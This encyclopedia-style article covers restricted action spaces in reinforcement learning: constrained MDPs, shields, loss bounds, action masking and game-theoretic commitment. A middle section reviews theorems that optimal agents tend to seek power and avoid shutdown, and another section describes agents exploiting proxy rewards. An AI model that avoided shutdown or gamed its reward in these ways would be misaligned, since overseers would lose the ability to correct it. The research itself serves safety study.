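# Restricted action spaces and constrained agents: how limits on available actions change what an agent can achieve

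## Restricting an agent: the basic model

A constrained agent is a decision-maker, usually a computer program, that is barred from some of the actions it could otherwise take. A warehouse robot may have to keep out of certain aisles, and a language model may have to write only text that fits a given format. Engineers impose such limits because they do not fully trust the agent or their own description of what they want from it. The limits can also reduce what the agent achieves, since the barred actions are sometimes useful. Most research on this loss, and on the benefits of the limits, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical feedback.

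Nearly all of this work rests on the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model that came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP describes an agent making choices over a series of steps. At each step the agent faces a situation, called a state. It takes one of the actions available there, collects a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The move may be partly random, so the model includes transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. These probabilities may depend on the present state and action but on nothing earlier, which is what the word "Markov" refers to. The states must therefore be defined to include any information from earlier steps that would help predict the next state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that sees its current camera image but not its own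 velocity. The robot could see the same image at two different velocities and end up in different positions after the same action, so the image alone is not enough to serve as a state.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, while a γ close to 1 gives substantial weight to later rewards.

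The value of a policy in a given state is the expected discounted total of its rewards starting from that state. The optimal value is the highest value that any permitted policy attains. The action value, written Q, is the expected discounted total from taking a given action now and then following a given policy, usually the optimal one. Optimal values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the optimal value of a state is the maximum, over the permitted actions, of the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted optimal value of the next state.

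V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R is the reward, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

### A delivery robot with two routes

As a running example, suppose a delivery robot takes one of two routes every morning. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.2 probability of a crash. The slow route earns 6 and never leads to a crash. A crash does not reduce the day's reward, and mechanics repair the robot overnight, so every morning is the same and the MDP has a single state. The discount factor is 0.9.

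A constant daily reward has a discounted total of ten times itself, so always taking the fast route is worth 100 and always taking the slow route is worth 60. Discounting crashes in the same way gives 0.2 × 10 = 2 expected crashes for always-fast and none for always-slow. The robot would crash about 73 times over a year of fast mornings, but the discounted total is only 2 because crashes after the first month or so have hardly any weight.

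Without any restriction, the optimal policy is always-fast, because the reward does not penalize crashes. Going fast every day is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. Going slow today and fast from tomorrow on is worth 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, or 4 less. Going slow every day is worth 60, or 40 less than always-fast.

### Four kinds of restriction

In this model, a restriction limits the agent to a smaller set of policies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formulates the problem as finding the highest-value policy among the feasible ones, which are those that satisfy a safety constraint. Designers can define the feasible set in different ways.

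The most direct way to restrict an agent is to remove actions. Each state then has a restricted action set, and the agent must give probability zero to everything outside it. Without the fast route, the robot has one policy left, worth 60. The Bellman equation changes only in that the maximum runs over the permitted actions, as *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. In that paper, the permitted actions are those to which a training method's starting policy gives nonzero probability. The method can never raise an action's probability from zero, so it converges to the optimum of the restricted problem, which may be worse than the optimum of the full problem. A restriction like this can arise without anyone intending it.

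A designer can also leave every action available and cap the average harm the policy does. To do this, the designer defines a second signal alongside the reward, called the cost, and limits its expected total. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP. If the cost is the number of crashes and the limit is 1, the always-fast policy is ruled out, but the always-slow policy is allowed, as are some policies that take the fast route on some mornings. Whether a fast trip today is acceptable therefore depends on what the policy does on all the other days.

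Filtering happens later, when the agent acts. An action mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero just before the agent chooses. A shield, which engineers compute from a model of the environment, blocks or replaces an unsafe choice. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that assigns a set of allowed actions to every state. If the policy's choice is in the set, the shield must leave it unchanged; otherwise, the agent takes an allowed action, such as the one with the highest estimated action value. A fixed shield of this kind has the same effect on executed behaviour as removing actions, so a robot whose shield blocks the fast route earns the same 60. But the underlying policy may still choose the fast route, in which case the robot will take it if someone switches off the shield.

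The remaining approach starts from trusted behaviour and needs no list of harms. The designer has a policy that seems acceptable, perhaps because people have watched it work for years, and limits how far the agent can depart from it. Suppose that policy is always-slow, and the designer, without having to define a crash, lets the robot take the fast route with probability at most 0.1 on any morning. The best the robot can do is an average daily reward of 6.4, which gives a value of 64, with 0.2 expected discounted crashes.

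In practice, the limit on distance often takes the form of a penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, subtract from the reward a term that grows as the agent's policy moves away from a "base policy", and developers who train language models on human feedback do something similar. The policy that scores highest under the penalty also earns the most reward of any policy at least as close to the base policy, because a policy that close with more reward would have scored higher. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of base policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), staying close to a weak base policy limits the agent's performance, while a looser penalty gives it room to exploit mistakes in the reward.

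### Limits after training and limits during it

A learning agent goes through many policies before it reaches its final one, and a limit on the final policy does not restrict the earlier ones. Suppose the delivery robot does not know the crash probability, and its owner wants a policy with no crashes. The robot might try the fast route on fifty mornings, crash about ten times, and go slow from then on. Its final policy meets the limit, but the owner has still paid for the repairs after each crash.

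*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates two requirements. The first is that the final policy should have the highest expected reward among policies whose expected cost stays below a threshold. The second is that the policy used in each training episode must also keep its expected cost below that threshold, even though the agent does not yet know how its environment behaves. Because the second requirement limits only an average, an individual episode can still exceed the threshold. The paper notes that many algorithms for constrained MDPs are safe "only at convergence". *ProSh* (2025) argues that the widely used Lagrangian methods, which turn the cost into an adjustable penalty on the reward, carry no formal guarantee either during training or for the final policy. Shields can act from the first step. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe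 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a model that the agent learns, and its guarantee holds with high confidence during both training and deployment.

An agent needs prior knowledge to stay safe while it learns. If it knows nothing about its environment, it cannot certify any policy as safe, because its first action might be disastrous. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume a rough model with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy stays within the limit, with some margin, in every environment compatible with that model. The delivery robot would have to know beforehand that the slow route is safe.

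Engineers face the same choice about when to apply a filter. Bista writes that adding it only at deployment is simple, but the policy may never learn to act safely without it. Running the filter during training as well makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on it.

### Why a restriction cannot raise the optimal value

In a fixed, fully known environment, every policy π has a definite value V(π). Let Π be the set of all policies, and Π′ the smaller set still available under a restriction.

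1. Every policy in Π′ is also in Π, and that includes the best policy in Π′.
2. So the highest V(π) in Π′ is at most the highest V(π) in Π.

This proof covers all four kinds of restriction because it doesn't depend on how the designer chose what to exclude. The two values are equal whenever an optimal policy remains available, so banning the slow route doesn't affect the robot's optimal value, while banning the fast route lowers it by 40. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025) uses the same inequality for a single choice and calls the gap regret. It gives the example of a pharmacy that cannot stock every medicine. A patient's regret is how much better the best drug for them is than the best one in stock, so it is zero if the pharmacy stocks their best drug.

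Reports of agents doing better under a restriction are still common, and many are true. In each true case, one of the proof's assumptions does not hold.

The proof assumes a perfect optimiser. It compares the best policy in each set, but a real learner has a limited number of trials and may find neither. Zhou and Mannor bound a learner's losses with an expression in which one term grows with the square root of the number of actions, so a learner can do better with a well-chosen short list than with the full range. Restriction can also make the search harder. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes how standard methods fail. Solving the Bellman equation may yield a policy outside the permitted set, and methods that adjust a policy's parameters in small steps may settle on a poor policy that no small change improves. Removing actions state by state avoids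 the first problem, because the maximum is taken over the remaining actions. The problem arises when the restriction links choices in different states, for example by requiring the policy to treat two different situations alike.

It also assumes that the reward is correct. Every value in the proof is calculated from the reward that the agent optimises, and that reward may omit something. Suppose each crash costs the robot's owner 30, but the reward doesn't include this. The true value of a fast morning is then 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, and the true value of always-fast is 40. Banning the fast route lowers the measured value from 100 to 60 but raises the true value from 40 to 60.

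Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in much more complex settings, including simulators of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation. In the traffic simulator, the agent's reward was average vehicle speed, a proxy for short total commuting time. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds were correlated with shorter commutes. When the agent optimised speed alone, the correlation broke down and commuting times were worse than under the base policy. Keeping the agent near the base policy could prevent this. They are less hopeful about explicit constraints, which they think only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. That objection is fair, but a constraint such as "do not crash" is often easier to specify than the exact penalty for a crash.

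Finally, the proof assumes that nobody else responds to the restriction. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, use the Traveler's Dilemma to show that extra options can hurt an agent when others do respond. Two travellers each name a sum from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower sum, but if the sums differ, the traveller who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If the first traveller can name only 100, the second does best by naming 99, and the first receives 97. If the first traveller can name any sum in the range, each has a reason to undercut the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither gains by switching alone, both name 2 and receive 2. The first traveller therefore receives 95 less than when restricted to 100.

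The proof fails here because "say 100" no longer has a fixed payoff. The payoff depends on the second traveller's reply, which in turn depends on what else the first traveller could have said. The harm disappears if the first traveller can commit openly before the other chooses, since, as Leonardos and Melolidakis note, a leader's payoff never falls when the leader's options grow. The equilibrium is also a poor forecast of human play, as people in experiments tend to name sums near the top of the range.

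## How much an agent loses when actions are removed

An agent can lose anything from none to all of its optimal value when actions are removed. A designer can calculate an upper bound on the loss before imposing a ban, using only the action values of the unrestricted problem and without solving the restricted one.

### A ceiling on the loss

Let V*(s) be the optimal value of state s and Q*(s, a) the optimal action value, both with every action available. For a given ban, the gap in a state is the difference between the best action value and the best permitted action value:

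gap(s) = max over all a of Q*(s, a) − max over permitted b of Q*(s, b)

The gap is how much the agent loses by obeying the ban for one step and then acting without it. Since the ban stays in force, the agent can lose again at later steps, and the derivation adds up these losses.

1. Let π be the policy that always takes the permitted action with the highest Q*. In the starting state s₀, the value of taking π's action and then acting freely is V*(s₀) − gap(s₀).
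2. Compare that with following π all the way. Both plans begin with the same action, so they earn the same first reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. They differ only from the next state s₁ onwards, where the expected difference, discounted by one step, is γ · E[V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁)]. Here V^π is the value of following π, and E is the expected value.
3. Adding the two parts gives V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = gap(s₀) + γ · E[V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁)].
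4. The same reasoning applies at s₁, s₂ and every later state, so V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[gap(s₀) + γ · gap(s₁) + γ² · gap(s₂) + …].
5. If G is the largest gap in any state, this sum is at most G · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = G/(1 − γ).
6. The best permitted policy does at least as well as π, so the loss from the ban is also at most G/(1 − γ).

The equation in step 4 is a case of the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Zhou and Mannor use the lemma to derive this ceiling.

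For the delivery robot, a single slow morning reduces value by 4, so the gap is 4 and the upper bound on the total loss is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Banning the fast route lowers the robot's value from 100 to 60, which matches the bound exactly because the robot faces the same state every morning and loses the full gap each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same daily gap would reduce the optimal value of 1,000 by 400, which is also a 40% loss.

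In most environments the ceiling is well above the true loss, for two reasons. The first is that the worst state may be rare. Suppose the owner bans the fast route only in the rain, and each morning has a one in ten chance of rain, independently of the others. The gap is still 4 on a rainy morning, so the ceiling is still 40. But the sum in step 4 counts the gap only on rainy mornings, so it comes to 0.1 × 40 = 4 if the first morning's weather is unknown when the robot starts.

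The other reason is that π ignores the ban's effect on later steps, which a good permitted policy takes into account. For example, a robot in a corridor has time to visit one of two rooms. One room has a parcel worth 10 in a closed cabinet, and the other has a parcel worth 8 on an open shelf. Each room is one step away, so with γ = 0.9 the parcels are worth 9 and 7.2 from the corridor. The owner then forbids the robot to open cabinets. The unrestricted action values still favour the cabinet room, because they include the reward for opening the cabinet. Policy π therefore goes to that room, collects nothing and loses 9. The best permitted policy goes to the shelf and loses 1.8. Since the gap in the cabinet room is 10, the ceiling is 100, which is more than the robot could have earned without the ban.

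A small upper bound on the loss is good evidence that removing the actions reduces the agent's performance only slightly. When the bound is large, the actual loss may still be small, and the designer has to solve the restricted problem to find it.

### Why losses do not add up

Suppose the delivery robot has a second fast route, which also earns 10 a day. If one fast route is banned, the robot loses nothing because it can use the other, but if both are banned, it loses 40. The two routes are substitutes, so the loss from banning one depends on whether the other is still open.

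When actions are useful only together, adding up the losses from removing each one overstates the loss from removing them all. If a robot has to turn a key and then pull a handle to get a parcel out of a cabinet, it loses the parcel whether one action is banned or both, so adding the separate losses would count the same parcel twice.

An engineer who bans each fast route separately will measure a loss of zero both times, and may conclude that the robot needs neither. Testing every combination of bans soon becomes impractical, since twenty actions have more than a million subsets. The ceiling helps because the designer calculates the gap for the whole set of banned actions at once. A ban on both fast routes has a gap of 4 and, as before, a ceiling of 40.

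### When the goal can vary

These losses are all defined for a single known reward. Designers often have to restrict an agent before they know what tasks it will get, and in those cases the average loss over possible tasks is the useful measure.

In a simple model, an agent can reach any one of n outcomes. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and the agent sees the rewards before it chooses. The best reward is below x exactly when all n rewards are below x, which has probability xⁿ. The expected best reward is therefore the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

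| Reachable outcomes (n) | Expected best reward | Expected loss from removing one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |

In the last column, an agent with no outcomes is assumed to earn 0. The entries equal 1/n × 1/(n + 1). The first factor is the probability that the removed outcome was the best one, and the second is the average lead of the best outcome over the runner-up. Losing one outcome reduces an agent's expected reward by 1% if it had ten independent outcomes and by 25% if it had two.

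The expected best reward depends heavily on whether the outcomes' rewards are independent. If all ten rewards were always equal to each other, it would be 0.5, as with a single outcome. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of an agent's freedom unless the actions lead to outcomes that differ in ways that matter for some goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend this average to whole MDPs. In their model the reward depends on the state the agent occupies. They first define the average optimal value of a state, which is the mean of V*(s) over a probability distribution of reward functions. They then make two corrections and call the result POWER:

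POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over reward functions of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into something like a reward per step and keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

With independent uniform rewards, a dead-end state has a POWER of 1/2. The agent collects the same reward R at every step, so V*(s) − R(s) is γR/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER gives R, whose mean is 1/2. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, which matches the table's entry for two outcomes. Turner and colleagues also consider a pair of states in which the agent can remain in the first but must return to it after one step in the second. POWER at the first state is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 +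 γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. It is lower than 2/3 because the agent can still reach both states but can occupy the second only every other step.

### Keeping options open

POWER depends on the choice of reward distribution. If the only reward is in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that don't depend on which states have the rewards. They take a reward function and consider all its permutations, which reassign the same rewards to different states. They say a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, it holds under at least as many permutations as the opposite comparison does.

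Their result on keeping options open compares two actions in the same state, here called the wide action and the narrow action. The result holds under two conditions.

- Every course of behaviour that can follow the narrow action must have a counterpart after the wide one. To check this, one records how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Swapping certain pairs of states must turn the records for the narrow action into some or all of those for the wide action.
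- From the starting state, the agent must be able to reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of the two, or an action with identical effects.

Under these conditions the wide action is optimal for most reward functions, at any discount factor. The proof swaps the rewards of the paired states. If a reward function makes the narrow action strictly better, the swapped version makes the wide action strictly better. Each reward function that favours the narrow action therefore has its own counterpart that favours the wide one, so at least as many favour the wide action as the narrow one. The wide action also leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, provided that the agent cannot return to the starting state after the narrow action.

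If a designer must ban one of two such actions, banning the wide one lowers the optimal value under at least as many permutations as banning the other, ties aside. Turner and colleagues are most interested in shutdown, which a model usually represents as a dead end. An agent that stays active can typically reach many other states where it could remain. They prove that when agents maximise average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any particular dead end if at least two other lasting destinations are available.

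An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action keeps an extra outcome within reach, but with independent uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, it is optimal with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the second. Banning an action that is seldom used can therefore still cause a large average loss.

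### Do these counts predict what agents do?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than drawing one at random. But they think it may be hard to find a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

On the second point, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on the values it has, whereas a count of permuted values describes other agents. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that the person will commit a crime. Training that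 teaches an agent anything about what people want would also make some permutations far more likely than others.

Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how the modeller defines the states. Suppose the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, so designers could prevent trouble by telling their agents about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same and value them alike, but this reply also undermines the original argument about shutdown, because it means the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's choice.

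The optimality requirement is easier to drop. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace it with a weaker property called retargetability. They illustrate it with a simplified Pac-Man game in which the player dies to a ghost, reaches an apple or reaches a cherry. Suppose these three endings have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the highest value dies in two of the six possible orders and survives in the other four.

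Many other decision procedures show the same tendency. Turner and Tadepalli define a procedure as a function that takes an input, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if a single rearrangement turns every input that makes death likelier into one that makes survival likelier. In that case, at least as many rearrangements of any input favor survival as favor death. If n rearrangements each meet this condition and no two of them ever produce the same input, the ratio of those favoring survival to those favoring death is at least n to 1, as with the 4 to 2 in Pac-Man. A procedure that picks endings at random is retargetable, but one that always heads for the ghost is not. This result answers the objection about optimality, but it still gives every rearrangement of the input equal weight, so Thorstad's objection remains.

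*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defence in which random goals represent an observer's ignorance, not a claim about training. The agent maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree. The observer has no reason to think the agent prefers one outcome over another, rules out no pattern of preferences, and assumes only that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Each option gives the agent access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option's set contains all of the other's lotteries and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the option with the larger set. This is because no goal makes the larger set worse, and some goals make the extra lottery the best one available.

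Removing actions produces nested sets of this kind whenever the removed actions led to lotteries the agent could not get another way. But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict choices under this much ignorance. His counterexample has three outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an even chance of the other two. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two worthless prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2.

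When a designer chooses between two bans, often neither leaves a set of options that contains the other's. Which ban causes the greater loss then depends on the agent's goals, and a general measure of power cannot determine it. POWER is a reasonable measure of the loss from a restriction when the agent will serve a wide mix of goals that matches the distribution used to calculate POWER. It is much weaker evidence about how one particular trained agent will behave, because that depends on how training shaped the agent's goals.

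### Choosing a small set of actions to keep

Zhou and Mannor ask how to choose a small set of actions that contains a nearly optimal one for almost every environment in a family. In their example, a pharmacy decides which medicines to stock, where the medicines are the actions and the patients are the environments. Medicines with similar compositions have similar effects, so a sensible pharmacy stocks a painkiller and an antibiotic before it stocks a second painkiller. Unlike the argument about POWER, this example has a real distribution of goals, and the pharmacy can study a sample of its patients before deciding what to stock.

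In the simplest version of the model, each action has a list of n features and each environment has a list of n weights. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. Suppose one medicine has the features (1, 0), for one unit of pain relief and no antibacterial effect. A second has (0, 1), and a third has (0.5, 0.5). For a patient whose weights are 3 and 1, the medicines are worth 3, 1 and 2. The third medicine's value is always the average of the other two, so it can never be better than both, and a pharmacy that stocks the other two loses nothing by leaving it out.

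An action is an extreme point if its features are not a mixture of other actions' features. The extreme points of a filled square, for example, are its four corners. Every other action's value is a weighted average of values at extreme points, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An agent that keeps all the extreme points therefore loses nothing in any environment when the other actions are removed. But there may be many extreme points. A disc has infinitely many, because every point on its edge is one.

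To get a shorter list, the designer has to accept some loss. One method is to keep a geometric ε-net, a set of actions spread evenly enough that every action's features lie within a distance ε of those of an action in the set. When the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the root-mean-square difference in value between two actions equals the distance between their features, so a fine net gives a small loss. But the number of actions in the net grows roughly as (1/ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of features. With ten features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.1, the net contains about ten billion actions.

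The alternative is to cover only the actions that are likely to be needed. The designer divides the extreme points into clusters of similar actions and assigns each cluster the probability that it contains the best action for a randomly drawn environment. A measure-theoretic ε-net includes at least one action from every cluster whose probability exceeds ε. Here ε is a probability, so there can be at most 1/ε such clusters, however many features the actions have. The net may include no actions from the other clusters.

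The algorithm can build such a net without knowing the clusters. It draws K environments at random, finds the best action in each, and keeps those actions. In an MDP, it does this separately for every state. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) points out that random sampling produces a measure-theoretic net with high probability for any fixed division into clusters. If a cluster contains the best action with probability p, all K draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. For example, if a group of similar medicines is best for 5% of patients, a sample of 60 patients misses it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, and a sample of 100 misses it with probability of about 0.006.

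Zhou and Mannor's guarantee has two parts. For each environment, take the gap in the state where it is largest. The expected size of this gap is at most the sum of a within-cluster term and a missed-cluster term. The within-cluster term covers the loss from using a representative in place of the best action in its cluster, so it shrinks as the clusters get tighter. The missed-cluster term is

√( Σ p(1 − p)^(2K) ) × D

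where the sum runs over the clusters and D is the root mean square of the largest difference in value between any two actions. With 20 equally likely clusters and 60 draws, the square root comes to 0.046, so missed clusters add at most 4.6% of D. Dividing the whole bound by 1 − γ turns it into a ceiling on the expected loss in value, as in the derivation for a single environment.

Someone must solve K problems with the full set of actions before anyone can benefit from the reduced set, although a weaker guarantee holds if the solutions are only approximately right. Because the bound is an average over environments, it can be small even when the loss in a rare environment is serious. An antidote that is the best choice for one patient in ten thousand will almost certainly be absent from a sample of 100. The algorithm accounts for how often an action is best but not for how much worse the next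 one would be, so a pharmacist would want to add the antidote by hand.

### When removing an action helps

The ceiling and the averages assume that nobody reacts to the ban. When other players do react, as in the Traveler's Dilemma, removing an action can raise an agent's payoff. Economists often illustrate this with an incumbent firm that holds a market and a second firm deciding whether to enter it. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

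| What happens | Incumbent's payoff | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 5 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 2 | −1 |

We can find the outcome by working backwards from the incumbent's choice. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 5 by accommodating and 2 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant foresees this and enters, since it gets 5 by entering and 0 by staying out, and the incumbent ends up with 5. The incumbent could threaten a price war beforehand, but the entrant would have no reason to believe it, because the incumbent would get 3 less by carrying out the threat.

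If the incumbent can no longer accommodate, an entrant would face a price war and get −1, so it stays out, and the incumbent's payoff rises from 5 to 10. An analyst who treated the entrant's behaviour as fixed would have predicted a fall from 5 to 2, because the incumbent would have to fight an entrant already in the market.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can strengthen its position by giving up some of its freedom of choice, provided the other side knows about it. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the bridge burning may decide not to attack. The book made this idea central to the study of bargaining.

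The benefit of giving up "accommodate" depends on whether the entrant believes the option is gone. If the incumbent gives it up secretly, the entrant still enters and the incumbent gets 2. If the entrant assigns probability p to the option being gone, its expected payoff from entering is −p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 6p, so it stays out only if p is above 5/6. The entrant might also enter by mistake, which would leave the incumbent with 2, so giving up the option raises the incumbent's average payoff only if the chance of such a mistake is below 5/8.

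## How a smaller action set changes learning

A perfect planner can ignore bad actions, but a learner has to find out which ones are bad, usually by trying them, and it gets less reward while it does so. Removing actions shortens this search, and the learner gets more reward overall if the shorter search saves more reward than the removed actions would have added.

### The trade-off in one formula

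Zhou and Mannor express this trade-off as a single bound. The simplest version of their model has one state, and the learner chooses an action in each of N rounds. Its total regret is the total reward it could expect from always taking the best action in the full set, minus the total reward it can expect from its actual choices.

Suppose the learner may use only a subset A. In each round, the best action in the full set may beat the best action in A, and the learner loses this amount however well it learns. It also loses the difference between the best action in A and the one it chose, which shrinks with practice. Adding up both losses over all rounds gives

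total regret ≤ C · √( |A| · N · log N ) + N · (expected loss per round from the missing actions)

where |A| is the number of actions in the subset, C is a constant and the logarithm is natural. The first term is a standard guarantee for Thompson sampling, a method in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over how good each action is. Every round it draws one guess from that distribution and takes the action that looks best under the guess. With the full action set the second term disappears, but the first term then contains the full number of actions.

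If C = 1 and N = 1,000,000, keeping 100 of 10,000 actions reduces the learning term from about 371,700 to about 37,200, or by roughly 0.33 per round. The subset therefore has the better bound if removing the other actions lowers the achievable reward by less than about 0.33 per round on average.

This break-even point falls as the number of rounds, N, grows, because the learning term grows only a little faster than the square root of N, while the loss from missing actions grows in proportion to N. Over 100 million rounds, the subset has the better bound only if it loses less than about 0.04 per round. A small subset suits a learner with few rounds, and a designer who expects a long run could start with the subset and add actions later.

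The calculation compares two upper bounds, and the actual regret could be far below either. Zhou and Mannor also note that the number of actions may matter less if the learner knows the actions' features. In their pharmacy, a trial of one painkiller would then give some information about the others, so shortening the list of actions would help the learner less.

### How an action mask works

A designer often knows that some actions are pointless in certain states. For example, a game character cannot walk through a wall or spend gold it does not have. An action mask removes such actions in each state, so it can shorten the search without reducing the value the agent can achieve.

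Engineers mostly use masks with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to increase expected reward. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Before this step, the mask sets the logits of forbidden actions to minus infinity or, in practice, to a huge negative number such as −100 million. The forbidden actions then have zero probability, and the probabilities of the allowed actions still add up to 1. Constrained decoding applies the same operation to a language model's next word.

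*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a case with four actions whose logits are all 1. Without a mask, each action has a probability of 0.25. If a mask forbids the third, each of the others has a probability of 0.25/0.75, or one third. If the agent then takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the mask affects the gradient, which determines how far each logit moves.

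| | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked policy is still differentiable, even though the mask changes the probabilities from outside the network. For each logit, the mask either leaves the number unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations have a derivative. The second row of the table therefore shows the correct gradient of the masked policy.

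The proof covers only programs that compute the gradient from the masked probabilities. A programmer could easily sample actions with the mask and then compute the update without it. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. The program would then use the first row and lower the forbidden action's logit, even though the agent never tried that action.

### Masks against penalties

The older approach lets the agent attempt forbidden actions and subtracts a penalty from its reward each time. Huang and Ontañón compared this approach with masking in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which a worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. Every command must name a unit on the map, and usually only two squares contain a unit that the agent can command. The mask ruled out invalid units and invalid attack targets, but the agent could still get other details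 of a command wrong. They trained each agent four times, for 500,000 steps per run, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

| Map size | Chance that a random square holds a usable unit | Final score with mask | Final score with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.125 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.020 | 40.0 | 0.5 |
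| 16 × 16 | 0.008 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.003 | 40.0 | 0.5 |

The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map, while the penalised agents took between 0.4% and 3.4%. The size of the penalty was also hard to choose. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 led to a perfect result but a penalty of 1 led to a score of zero, apparently because the larger penalty discouraged the agent from exploring at all.

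Naive masking did better than expected given its faulty gradient. It scored 59.6 on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking, and the policy changed much more abruptly between updates.

These experiments cover one task in one game and do not explain why agents learn so badly without a mask. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained agents in Craftax, a game with a dungeon where the "descend" action works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask tries to descend in many places before it first reaches a staircase. Nothing useful happens, so each update lowers the score of "descend". The network uses the same parameters in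 every state, so the score also falls for the staircase the agent has not yet seen.

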